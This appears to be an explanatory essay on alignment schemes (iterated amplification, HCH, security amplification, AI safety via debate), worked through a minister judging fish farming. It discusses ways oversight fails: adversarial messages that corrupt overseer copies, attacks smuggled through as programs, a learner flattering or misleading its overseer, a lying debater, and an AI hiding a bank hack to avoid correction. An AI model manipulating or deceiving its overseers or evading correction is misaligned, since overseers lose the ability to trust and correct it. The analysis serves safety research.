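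None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its learner but the other two would probably fall short. He hoped all of them would agree with H's enlightened judgment, at least if she was prudent and wise, but said he didn't know whether they would. A more guarded H makes the system more likely to reflect her interests but also less capable. For moral questions max-HCH looks the riskiest, because its learner can get a high score from the minister by flattering or misleading her.

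Iterated amplification is the practical method for approaching HCH in small steps. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe how a person H would train a model X:

1. X starts by answering at random, so it is no help to H.
2. H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, puts it to X and reads the reply. She repeats this a fixed number of times and then answers the original question.
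3. The developers train X to give, by itself, the answer that H gave with X's help. This is the distillation step.
4. H goes on answering questions with the improved X, and the developers go on training X to imitate the pair.

The model X first learns to copy the answers that a person, H, can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into subquestions X can already answer, and X learns to copy those answers too. To save H's time, the developers train a second model to imitate how she picks subquestions and combines the replies, and this model generates most of the training data. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

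The 2012 formula was only a goal, and developers would still have needed a way to train an AI to pursue it. Amplification is a training method, and nobody writes its goal down. Christiano and colleagues explain that the objective is implicit in how H combines the answers to subquestions, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. If the minister always gives a fish's pain a tenth of the weight of a hen's when she combines the answers, X learns that weighting without anyone stating it.

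For X to speak for the minister after many rounds, each round has to preserve the right property. In symbols,

$X_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}^H(X_n))$.

Suppose $X_n$ gives answers that H would accept on a fuller view. For the next model to do the same, H working with several copies of $X_n$ must give acceptable answers to somewhat harder questions, and the new model must imitate those answers without changing anything that matters. If both conditions hold in every round, the final model's answers are acceptable too. Christiano likes this structure because the system in training is never far ahead of one that people already trust.

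Developers can't easily tell from outside whether the conditions hold. Suppose that after fifty rounds X reports that fish don't matter at all. The minister might have reached the same view after enough thought, or a slight bias in the imitation might have grown with each round. Comparing the report with her present opinions wouldn't settle the question, because amplification is meant to improve on those opinions. Training also discards the tree of subquestions and leaves X free to reach its answers in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because dividing a problem is often less efficient than considering it whole. But it also means that the subquestions H would have asked may not show X's real reasons for a moral verdict.

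### The translator's problem

Dai's main objection to amplification is that people have much knowledge that they can apply only to whole problems. His example is a fluent translator, who has learned from an enormous number of sentences and can't explain most of what she knows, so the only way to use her knowledge is to show her a whole sentence. If an amplification tree splits the sentence into single words and gives each to a different copy of her, the translation will be about as good as one made by looking up each word in a dictionary.

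How serious this is depends on how much each person may see. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who can read any request in ordinary language, from a low-bandwidth one, who accepts only inputs from a finite set. Even with high-bandwidth overseers, it is unclear whether someone could solve a textbook problem in fifteen minutes by delegating to people who don't understand the subject and have fifteen minutes each with the book. Christiano had proposed low-bandwidth overseers to protect the copies against manipulative messages, and he accepted that the system would lose abilities. After enough rounds, it might know no French and be able to recommend only consulting a dictionary. He hoped that a large enough group of these "impoverished" overseers could still learn whatever it needed from the outside world.

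Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) extended the argument to corrigibility, which here means roughly being helpful to a user while keeping her in control. A helpful assistant has to notice when a request is ambiguous, form a picture of the person who made it, and balance her instructions against her morals. All of this draws on knowledge that people can't put into words, so an overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally without realizing it. Learning from outside experts doesn't avoid the problem, because the system may manipulate them if it shows them large pieces, and they can't use what they know if it shows them small ones.

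The argument seems at least as strong for moral judgment. The minister might watch workers empty a tank and see at once that they are being callous, though she couldn't define callousness. If one copy learns how long the fish spend out of water and another learns what the workers earn, no copy sees the callousness. A defender of amplification can reply that people have also judged at a glance that interracial marriage was wrong, and that it is better to drop such reactions. But decomposition drops whatever H can't put into words, which can include moral perception as well as prejudice.

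Christiano answered Dai by separating bad intentions from incompetence. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, which a reasonably capable system should avoid and which people could recover from anyway. The case would be different if the AI hid the hack *because* the user would have corrected it. He thinks a system's other mistakes can be fixed as long as it doesn't try to escape correction.

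That is a good reply if the aim is intent alignment. It is weaker when amplification has to supply a value target, because getting the person's values wrong is then the failure that matters. If the tree can no longer recognize callousness, its users may rely on its moral conclusions for years before anyone notices the error and can correct it.

Christiano also told Dai that amplification seemed to him the most plausible way for an AI to learn values, since he knew of no better proposal for learning a value function. But he warned that much depends on how H words her subquestions. If she asks "What behavior is best according to these values?", she treats a first guess as final. She should ask what to do given that these values are her *best guess*, because the answer can then include finding out more. In the fish tree, a copy who is told to find the best policy for a weight of one tenth has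 no reason to consult the minister again, and might treat it as an obstacle if she changed her mind.

### Yudkowsky's 2018 challenge

Yudkowsky published a longer criticism in 2018, alongside Christiano's replies. Both accept that a group of well-meaning people can form a system that isn't well-meaning. Yudkowsky adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole converses in Chinese. If the room understands something that the person inside doesn't, Yudkowsky said, she can't make it express her own tastes, even to order the food she likes. He thinks an agent's good values apply to what the agent understands, so they don't carry over to a larger system whose workings no member can follow.

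The copies who act out a Turing machine in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* are an extreme case. However kind the minister is, the program would give the same output, because her copies see only states and symbols. A tree gets its power most easily from procedures like this one, in which H's values have no effect.

Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned only if something in it is searching for results that score well by the wrong standard. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that if the copies set up a harmful search by accident, the original problem returns. So H has to know which questions are dangerous to ask, and common sense won't be enough.

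Yudkowsky also doubted that short-lived copies could reach difficult ideas. He imagined agents who start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop. He asked how a system of them could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks that nobody can understand without calculus. The example is dated, since today's language models already know calculus. But they learned it from the writing of millions of people, whose attitudes to fish also influence the answer to every subquestion, so the answers reflect the minister's own judgment less. Some moral understanding may also take longer than a day to acquire. Someone who has kept animals for twenty years may know things about them that she can't explain to a colleague in a paragraph.

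Another of his examples concerned AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo could improve by training on its own searches because the rules of Go determine who has won. A different network might have no access to the result but make slightly better moves when it runs for longer. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after a hundred steps, continue from there, and repeat the process. The result would improve only as far as the original network's opinions allowed. A moral tree is in the same position, because only H's judgment is available to score answers about fish farming. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for as long as she likes. He believes that people who think for long enough will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions they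 face.

Yudkowsky found imitation the most exciting part of the proposal. A perfect copy of a decent person would be decent, while an AI trained to earn that person's approval might have learned other aims. But he objected that perfect imitation would require an AI considerably smarter than the person, and people would already have to know how to make that AI safe. If the imitation is imperfect, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points duller would be fine, but a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from him could differ in any way they can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He planned to have a smarter overseer inspect how each new model reaches its answers, and he hoped to ensure that being duller wouldn't make a model misaligned.

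Yudkowsky concluded that the method couldn't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its builders already had one. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate but thought other approaches faced many of them too. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether people can break cognitive work into pieces, and wanted to settle that with experiments on concrete tasks. Yudkowsky conceded that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, but doubted that copies who live for one day could amount to one.

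### Whether thinking comes apart

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the idea that HCH resembles one person thinking for a long time. He compares it to an infinite bureaucracy, in which everybody has underlings and nobody thinks about anything for long. HCH works only if people can divide problems into parts small enough to solve separately. He grants that copying people might change a great deal, but thinks HCH is a terrible way to organize the copies.

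Defenders give choosing a house as an example of a problem that does factor. The buyer could send one clone to check the safety of each neighbourhood, another to check prices and another to see how pleasant each is to walk around. Other clones could combine these reports and compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. This works because the buyer knows in advance what she cares about, and the same features matter in every neighbourhood. The minister doesn't have such a checklist for fish, and much of her moral reflection consists of working out what should be in one.

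The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied to Wentworth that the resemblance to long thought needn't be exact, and that it would be enough if a large team of non-expert copies could together match an expert, for example at drafting a business contract. That standard is reasonable for supervising AI on practical tasks, but it isn't enough for the purpose for which HCH was defined. A team might argue as skilfully as the minister would after a thousand years and still reach a different view of fish, which would make it a poor model of her considered judgment. Christiano himself said only that *if all goes well* one can think of HCH as a human thinking for a long time. He added that one can't assume a person who lived for ten thousand years would keep her good values either.

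The early experiments tested much easier kinds of decomposition. When OpenAI announced the method in 2018, it assumed that people can do very small instances of a task, such as telling whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and can assemble larger tasks from small ones. Christiano and colleagues tried the training loop on five toy problems, with a fixed algorithm in place of the human. The problems included finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, and working out where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training used tens of millions of solved problems.

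These results are evidence that the loop can be stable even though X learns from a moving target, with no outside objective. But every problem had a known answer and could be divided exactly into smaller problems. For example, sixty-four shuffles are the same as thirty-two shuffles followed by thirty-two more.

Ought, a non-profit research organization, tested decomposition with human participants. In one experiment, participants evaluated claims about film reviews, and each saw only one step of the argument. This is closer to HCH, since real people had to rely on work they hadn't seen. But it tested how well the group could judge a claim about a text, which anyone can check by reading the whole review. A comparable experiment on a moral question could ask one person to judge fish farming after thinking about the whole question for a week, and a similar person to judge it using only other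 people's answers to subquestions. If their verdicts differed, the experimenters would still have to decide who had judged better.

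## How errors and persuasive ideas spread inside an amplification tree

Even if moral questions divide neatly into parts, the minister at the top of an amplification tree has to rely on answers she hasn't checked, to questions she mostly hasn't seen. Some of those answers will be wrong, meaning she would reject them on a fuller view. Random mistakes, adversarial inputs or memetic attractors can cause these errors, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others.

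A random mistake is one that another copy of the minister probably wouldn't make. In the fish-farming tree, a copy near the bottom might misread a report and write that trout lose consciousness nine seconds after leaving the water, when the report gives nine minutes. The copy above her then concludes that slaughter is quick, and the minister counts it as a small harm.

An adversarial input is a message that makes a person give an answer she would reject if she considered the matter more fully. Suppose a copy of the minister, reading about fish, finds a clever paragraph arguing that anyone who cares about fish must also care about bacteria, so caring about fish is absurd. The argument is bad, but it persuades her. She puts it in her answer because it seems to be the most important thing she has found, and it persuades the copy above her too, because both are copies of the same person. *Understanding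 Iterated Distillation and Amplification* warns that one corrupted copy can corrupt others, and that a larger tree has more copies where corruption could start.

A memetic attractor is an idea or style of thought that repeated consultation drifts towards, whether or not it is true or good. It can arise without any bad message. Copies who have to summarize four replies in a paragraph may keep the numbers and drop the doubts, because numbers are easier to combine. Each summary could be fair by ordinary standards, but after five levels the minister would receive a total for suffering and wouldn't learn that one copy thought fish farming showed contempt for animals. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano described an extreme version, in which the group selects for whatever patterns spread best through it until some pattern behaves like a powerful agent with its own aims. He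 thought this was probably solvable but found it "pretty complicated and confusing".

### How often one mistake matters

Take a tree in which each copy asks four subquestions and there are five levels below the top. It has $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$ nodes. If each copy makes a random mistake with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake somewhere in the tree is

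$1 - 0.999^{1365} \approx 74\%$.

An obvious remedy is to put every question to three copies and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, so an error rate of $p$ becomes $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For $p = 0.1\%$ that is about three in a million, and the chance of a mistake anywhere in the tree falls to about 0.4%. This takes three times as many answers, or 4,095, if the three copies can share the answers to their subquestions. If each copy writes her own subquestions and each of those is also put to three copies, the tree needs more than 800,000 answers.

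Most mistakes in the tree may do no harm anyway. Let $s$ be the chance that one wrong reply makes the copy who receives it answer wrongly too. If these chances are also independent, the top answer is wrong this often:

| Chance $s$ that a wrong reply misleads its reader | Five levels below the top | Ten levels below the top |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 73% |
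| 100% | 74% | almost 100% |

Each copy receives four replies, so if $4s$ is below 1, mistakes die out on the way up the tree and adding levels does little harm. If $4s$ is above 1, mistakes accumulate, and a deep tree is much less reliable than the person being copied.

The minister would catch a reply that says fish are plants. She would be less likely to notice if a copy had given a fish's pain a fifth of the weight of a hen's when, on reflection, she would have chosen a tenth. A false statement about slaughter may conflict with other replies, but a slightly wrong weight conflicts with none of them and goes directly into the total. So $s$ is probably higher for questions of value than for questions of fact, even though only H can answer questions of value.

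### When the copies share a weakness

Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose the minister's error rate is 0.1% because she *always* gets one question in a thousand wrong. For example, she might be so poor at imagining large numbers that ten million suffocating fish seem hardly worse to her than ten thousand. All three copies would then make the same mistake, and the majority vote would leave the error rate at 0.1% while taking three times the work. On a question she gets wrong 60% of the time, voting makes an error more likely, since by the same formula the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

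Even language models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. In a tree made of copies of one person or one model, the copies should share even more of their mistakes.

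Christiano therefore treats the two cases as separate problems. *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a group of Paul Christianos, each of whom has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. Reliability amplification would combine them into a group that wants this on only one day in a billion. But if a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies of him would produce ten saboteurs. Security amplification is the problem of making the group harder to attack in this way than any of its members.

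His method for reliability amplification is more elaborate than a majority vote, because a question such as what to do about fish farms has many acceptable answers. Three copies talk, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system chooses at random among the most popular. If one copy has gone bad, the other two can hopefully still recognize each other's proposals as sound. If so, the method fails mainly when two copies go bad at once, which has a probability of about $3\varepsilon^2$ for a small error rate $\varepsilon$.

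This depends on the good copies being able to agree. In Christiano's counterexample, each copy picks at random from a hundred possible answers, ninety-nine good and one bad. If copies with different good answers can't agree, they may have no way to tell which answer is bad, and the error rate stays at 1%. A bad copy can also tip the vote towards the worse of two decent proposals. If it is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them.

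Longer plans are harder because the copies have to agree on the reasons for a plan as well as its first step. Otherwise, no other copy can continue the plan if the one that made it fails. This discussion leaves the copies less time to think about the question itself. Amplification makes the system more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification does the reverse. Christiano thought it plausible but uncertain that alternating the two would improve both capability and reliability overall.

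Talking before the vote may also make the copies' mistakes less independent. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave language models reasoning problems alongside other agents and found that the size of the majority and the length of the interaction both influenced how much the models conformed. If copies of the minister behave similarly, the third copy's approval may reflect the opinion of the other two. Collecting written judgments before the discussion would reduce this effect but wouldn't help with a weakness all three had from the start.

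### Making questions too small to carry an attack

Security amplification assumes that a message has to be fairly complicated to corrupt a sensible person. If the tree splits every complicated message into simple pieces, no copy of that person reads anything that could corrupt her.

Christiano measures how complicated a question is by how likely a well-meaning person would be to produce it when picking questions at random. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability of picking question $Q$, its complexity is

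$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$.

With logarithms to base 2, each extra bit of complexity makes a question half as likely. In his definition the person follows one particular strategy half the time, which is to think of a random question and then take one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. A subquestion $Q'$ that could have come from many different questions $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ therefore has a high probability. If each question has $N$ subquestions,

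$\mu(Q') \geq \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$.

For $N = 16$, a subquestion is simpler than the question that produced it if all the questions that could have produced it are together more than 32 times as likely as the one that did. To be simpler, it has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. "How long does it take to kill a trout?" easily meets this condition, since a fish farmer or a cook might ask it too. A subquestion that quotes the whole bacteria argument and asks whether it is sound doesn't meet the condition, and it carries the attack with it.

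Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest message that would corrupt one person, and $k_0$ the complexity of questions too basic to split further. If $k_0$ is less than $k_A$, the group can break any dangerous message into harmless pieces. An attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one member, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity, but expected that someone could find a better one.

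Christiano also estimated how well developers could test the assumption that simple questions are safe. One person producing a question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. People looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as people sampling at random. He concluded that developers could check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and said he would be surprised if any of them corrupted a careful overseer told about the known dangers. He felt "pretty safe" relying on $10^8$ questions and "pretty unsafe" with $10^{30}$, but didn't know at what number in between attacks would begin.

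An attack in this sense makes a copy stop cooperating, for example by lying to the group or ignoring its instructions. A copy who has accepted the bacteria argument is still honest and helpful when she passes on her mistaken view of fish, so testers looking for saboteurs could find nothing wrong with her. To test a tree that has to find out what the minister would value, they would also need to look for honest errors, which are probably both more common and harder to recognize.

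### Meta-execution

A question is hard to split if someone has to read all of it first. Christiano's proposed solution, meta-execution, lets the copies work on a message that none of them sees in full. As in strong HCH, a message can contain pointers, which here can refer to other messages as well as to copies.

In his example, an agent fails badly whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Suppose the minister has this weakness and someone sends the tree a letter containing the phrase. One copy learns only that the letter includes a sentence with a list of words. For each word, another copy has read it and will answer questions about what it means. By questioning them, the first copy can work out that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something, and she passes this on in her own words. Together, the copies may understand the letter without any of them reading the phrase.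 They can also vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't easily get them to reassemble the phrase.

Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano suggests that one copy could look at an outline of the reasoning, in which one statement follows from two others, while different copies check the individual steps. This might work well on the bacteria argument, which relies on the claim that no difference between a fish and a bacterium matters morally. That claim looks weak when considered alone.

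Other weaknesses lie in single intuitions that nobody can break down further, such as horror at a thought experiment. Participants in the tree could change the thought experiment's details to see whether the horror persists, and treat it as one piece of evidence among others.

An argument might still convince the minister when she examines an outline of how she evaluated it, then an outline of that evaluation, and so on without end. Further splitting would not stop such an argument. Christiano wasn't sure it should count as an attack, since she approves of her reasons for accepting it at every level. If idealized reflection constitutes values, then almost by definition it is not an attack. But if reflection only detects values, accepting the argument could be the worst kind of error, because nothing inside the tree could expose it.

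When Christiano published the proposal in 2016, he said the largest uncertainty was whether meta-execution could work at all while preserving the copies' good intentions. In a later note, he said the basic approach to security still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work.

### What short messages leave out

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts Christiano's limits into word counts. A range of $10^8$ to $10^{30}$ possible messages corresponds to 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 2 to 7 words if the writer can combine any words from a vocabulary of 10,000. The question "Is it wrong to kill an animal painlessly if it has no plans for its future?" has sixteen words, which is longer than the limit Christiano felt safe with.

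If a person can receive only a fixed set of short messages, developers could record her reply to each one in a table and replace her with it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that such a system no longer learns from humans how to reason. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from their instructions. For moral questions, they would also have to work out how to tell good philosophy from bad, which philosophers do largely by judgment.

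Christiano accepted part of this. He thought that a small set of simple questions might be enough to build arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, and that finding such a core was an important problem. He expected this core to automate the process humans use to answer philosophical questions, not to contain the answers. He thought there was about a 50% chance that amplification, if it works well, will use a core people understand. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messy one learned from humans.

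Dai's objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* applies here too, because limits that keep out attacks also keep out the tacit knowledge that moral judgment needs. A commenter in the same discussion described a trade-off in which overseers with plenty of information may be competent but open to corruption, while tightly restricted overseers may keep their good intentions but be incompetent. The commenter didn't know whether any level of restriction in between would be good enough.

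Christiano replied that the core doesn't have to start out good at these things. He hoped for one that never works against its user's control and becomes more competent as the tree grows, including at understanding the user, noticing ambiguity and weighing what it could learn from her against the risk of changing her values. He had some evidence that whole patterns can be broken down into small claims, from playing three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows by making increasingly simple claims about it. One player might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, and then that two lines meet at a certain angle. If the players end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge is allowed to look at it. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily.

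The game answers Dai's objection better for pictures than for morals. A judge can settle a dispute about a pixel by looking at it, but it is hard to think of an equally small fact that would settle whether the workers emptying a fish tank are callous. Christiano also granted that, even with such a core, it would still be unclear whether people can avoid value drift while they deliberate.

Limiting copies to short messages may not protect the tree as a whole, even if it protects each copy. Copies who see only a few symbols at a time can still run any program together, as in the proof about weak HCH. An attacker could therefore send a long message that works as a program, and the tree might run it while each copy handles a harmless fragment. The limits would then make the attack harder to notice, because no copy would see enough to become suspicious.

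### Searching for the most convincing argument

Christiano's test involves questions picked roughly at random, but a tree often picks its arguments by how good they look. Suppose the minister asks for the strongest argument that fish don't matter. The copies below her consider many candidates and send up the most convincing. If a fraction $q$ of possible arguments would mislead her badly, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does so is

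$1 - (1-q)^n$.

Suppose $q$ is one in ten billion. A test of 100 million random arguments would then have only about a 1% chance of finding a misleading one, so the developers would probably declare the minister safe. But a search through 100 billion arguments would almost certainly find one, and the tree of 1.1 billion copies discussed earlier could produce that many in a day if each copy wrote about a hundred. Even if no copy wished the minister harm, the misleading argument would have a good chance of being chosen, because the copies select for whatever convinces her.

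Training can have the same effect if the distillation step rewards a model for high ratings from the minister, as in max-HCH, because this is in effect a search for her weaknesses. Training the model to imitate her answers does not directly encourage that search.

A tree could search less hard, for example by choosing at random among the better arguments instead of always taking the top one. A rare misleading argument would then be less likely to reach the minister, but so would a rare argument that is unusually good, and finding such arguments is much of the reason for building a large tree.

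### What happens when language models talk to one another

Attractors have appeared in experiments with language models, though none of these systems was an amplification tree. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač, Léger and colleagues (2024) set up chains of fifty steps in which a model received a text, wrote a new one and passed it to the next model. Some models had to rephrase the text, some to continue it, and some to write a new text inspired by it. The experimenters tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were.

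Small biases that were hardly noticeable in a single output accumulated along the chain, and texts that started out different tended to become more alike. This tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended.

A chain like this resembles one path from the bottom of a tree to the top, since each model sees only what the previous one wrote. But the models weren't trying to answer a question, and nobody compared several replies or checked them. The result about instructions is mildly encouraging for amplification, where most subquestions are narrow, but less so for the open-ended questions about weight and principle near the top of a moral tree.

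*System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given very little instruction. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and similar themes, often with expressions of gratitude, some Sanskrit, or nearly blank messages. In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it hadn't intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

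The two speakers were copies of one model, as in HCH, so neither had an independent point of view that could help it resist the drift. But they shared a long conversation with no task, which is closer to strong HCH, where copies can converse, than to weak HCH, where each copy gets one question and returns one answer. Giving the model a specific task or role reduced the effect, but in automated tests the model still reached the same state within fifty turns about 13% of the time.

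A group can also develop a bias that its members don't have. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models from a population, asked both to choose a name from a list, and rewarded matching choices and penalized different ones. Each model had access only to its own recent rounds. The whole population came to use one name. Some names won more often than others even when individual models, tested before any interaction, showed no preference between them. A committed minority could also overturn an established convention once it was large enough.

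Testing each copy of the minister separately could therefore miss a bias that appears only when the copies consult one another. The names were arbitrary, however, and the models earned rewards for agreeing. An amplification tree needn't reward agreement, but its designers could accidentally reward it by training copies to give answers that a consistency checker approves of.

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, provides the closest evidence on the rate $s$ at which wrong replies mislead their readers. They had groups of language models of differing ability discuss questions with known answers over several rounds. Accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, even in groups where the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Models often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading another model's reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed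 reasoning instead of challenging it. These models were discussing as equals, while a copy in a tree reads replies from below and can ask for more. The experimenters could also count the harmful changes of mind because they had an answer key. Without an answer key, the transcript may not show whether a copy who changes her view of fish after reading a reply has learned something or simply given in.

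## Debate between AI systems on moral questions

When a copy in an amplification tree gives in to a bad argument, nobody else in the tree gains by pointing it out. Debate adds an opponent who does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may both give the same one.
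3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads everything and picks the winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so training pushes each system towards whatever wins most often.

The judge follows an instruction, such as to choose the debater that said the most useful true thing. After training, a user can skip the debate and take one system's opening answer, because a system that has learned which answers win should start with a winning answer.

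Each debate follows a single line of argument. In an example about where a traveller should go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or prices. But if Alice is skilled and the passport was her best objection, its failure is evidence that her other objections would have failed too.

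The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with whatever the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. In their one formal experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a simple classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The lying program did much better when it didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

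### What the complexity result assumes about the judge

To find out how far a weak judge could get, Irving and colleagues replace the person with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. It returns 1 if it sides with Alice and 0 if it sides with Bob. If Alice makes one statement $x$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, she can force a win on question $q$ exactly when

$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$.

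In words, there is something she can say that convinces the judge whatever Bob answers. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

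Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes are below $2^{100}$ and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in two, and they continue. After a hundred steps they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies $H$ without error. We can choose $H$ to suit the problem, such as a primality test for primes or the minister for fish farming. In the fish farming case, the game computes what the formula gives for the minister, so the result will reflect any weakness she has, such as difficulty imagining large numbers.

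Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy. They worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, training them, or finding out which questions people can't judge reliably. They acknowledge that someone could accept debate for telling cats from dogs but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where it may be impossible to argue people out of a mistaken moral feeling.

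### From verdicts to values

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell use the same game to learn what people value. They define values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. If someone asks the minister directly whether she prefers cheap trout or a ban, she gives her quick reaction. She may answer more accurately if asked which she prefers in light of a particular argument. In a debate, each side searches for the arguments that would matter most to her. If the judges' verdicts approximate what they would conclude on reflection, a system trained to win will learn to give those conclusions.

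Irving and Askell point out that any alignment scheme is also a proposed definition of alignment. Debate's implicit definition is that an answer is right if a judge would accept it at the end of a well-played game. They expect debate to work for judges above some threshold of ability and to make matters worse for judges below it, because it amplifies either the judge's reasoning or her biases. They call the threshold an intuition, don't know which side of it people are on, and note that it might vary widely between questions.

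Researchers can measure a judge's ability by giving her questions with known answers. Irving and Askell put known answers first on their list of requirements for a good experiment, and they propose starting with such questions and moving towards questions of value. Applying the results to moral questions assumes that someone who judges debates about physics well will also judge moral debates well. Irving and Askell list whether this is true as an open question.

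### A short debate about fish farming

Suppose the question for the minister is whether it is wrong to farm trout for food the way farms do now. Alice says yes and Bob says no. The facts in this debate are invented.

| Move | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Alice claims that trout stay conscious for several minutes during slaughter. | Measurements on farms |
| Bob replies that stunning would prevent this, so farming itself isn't to blame. | Trials of stunning equipment |
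| Alice points out that the question is about present farms, and that few of them stun. | The wording of the question and a survey |
| Bob argues that a few minutes of a trout's pain matter less than a family's cheap meal. | The minister's moral intuition |
| Alice recalls that the minister banned a quicker way of killing hens, although it also made food cheaper. | The minister's record |
| Bob answers that hens have richer mental lives, so their pain counts for more. | Research on both animals, then the minister's moral intuition |

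Checkable facts help rebut Bob's point about stunning, which might have satisfied a minister thinking alone. Alice's reminder about the hens reveals a possible conflict between two of the minister's own judgments, so a debate can prompt the mutual adjustment that Rawls described. But the debate doesn't settle which judgment she should give up. She could restrict trout farming or lift the ban on the quicker method for hens.

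The debate ends with the question of whether a richer mental life makes the same pain worse. Neither side can break this into smaller questions whose answers the minister could look up, so her reaction decides who wins. Bob therefore has a reason to steer the debate towards whichever intuition she is most likely to share, and to choose examples that strengthen it.

Because the debate follows one line of argument, it also leaves out most of the considerations in the earlier fish-farming tree. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. This works well if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works otherwise. For example, the minister might accept causing pain when people need the food, and accept painless killing for pleasure, but think that painful killing for pleasure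 is wrong. A debate that considers only pain or only pleasure would miss her reason.

### What honesty could mean without an agreed fact

Alice would be lying if she made up the figure for slaughter, but it is much less clear what would make her dishonest about whether a trout's pain outweighs a cheap meal. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar difficulty outside ethics in *Debate update*, which reports tests of the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found it so hard to say when a claim counts as true that they had judges decide which of two answers was *better*. That is sensible for physics, where the better answer is usually the more accurate one, but in ethics, asking which answer is better raises the original question again.

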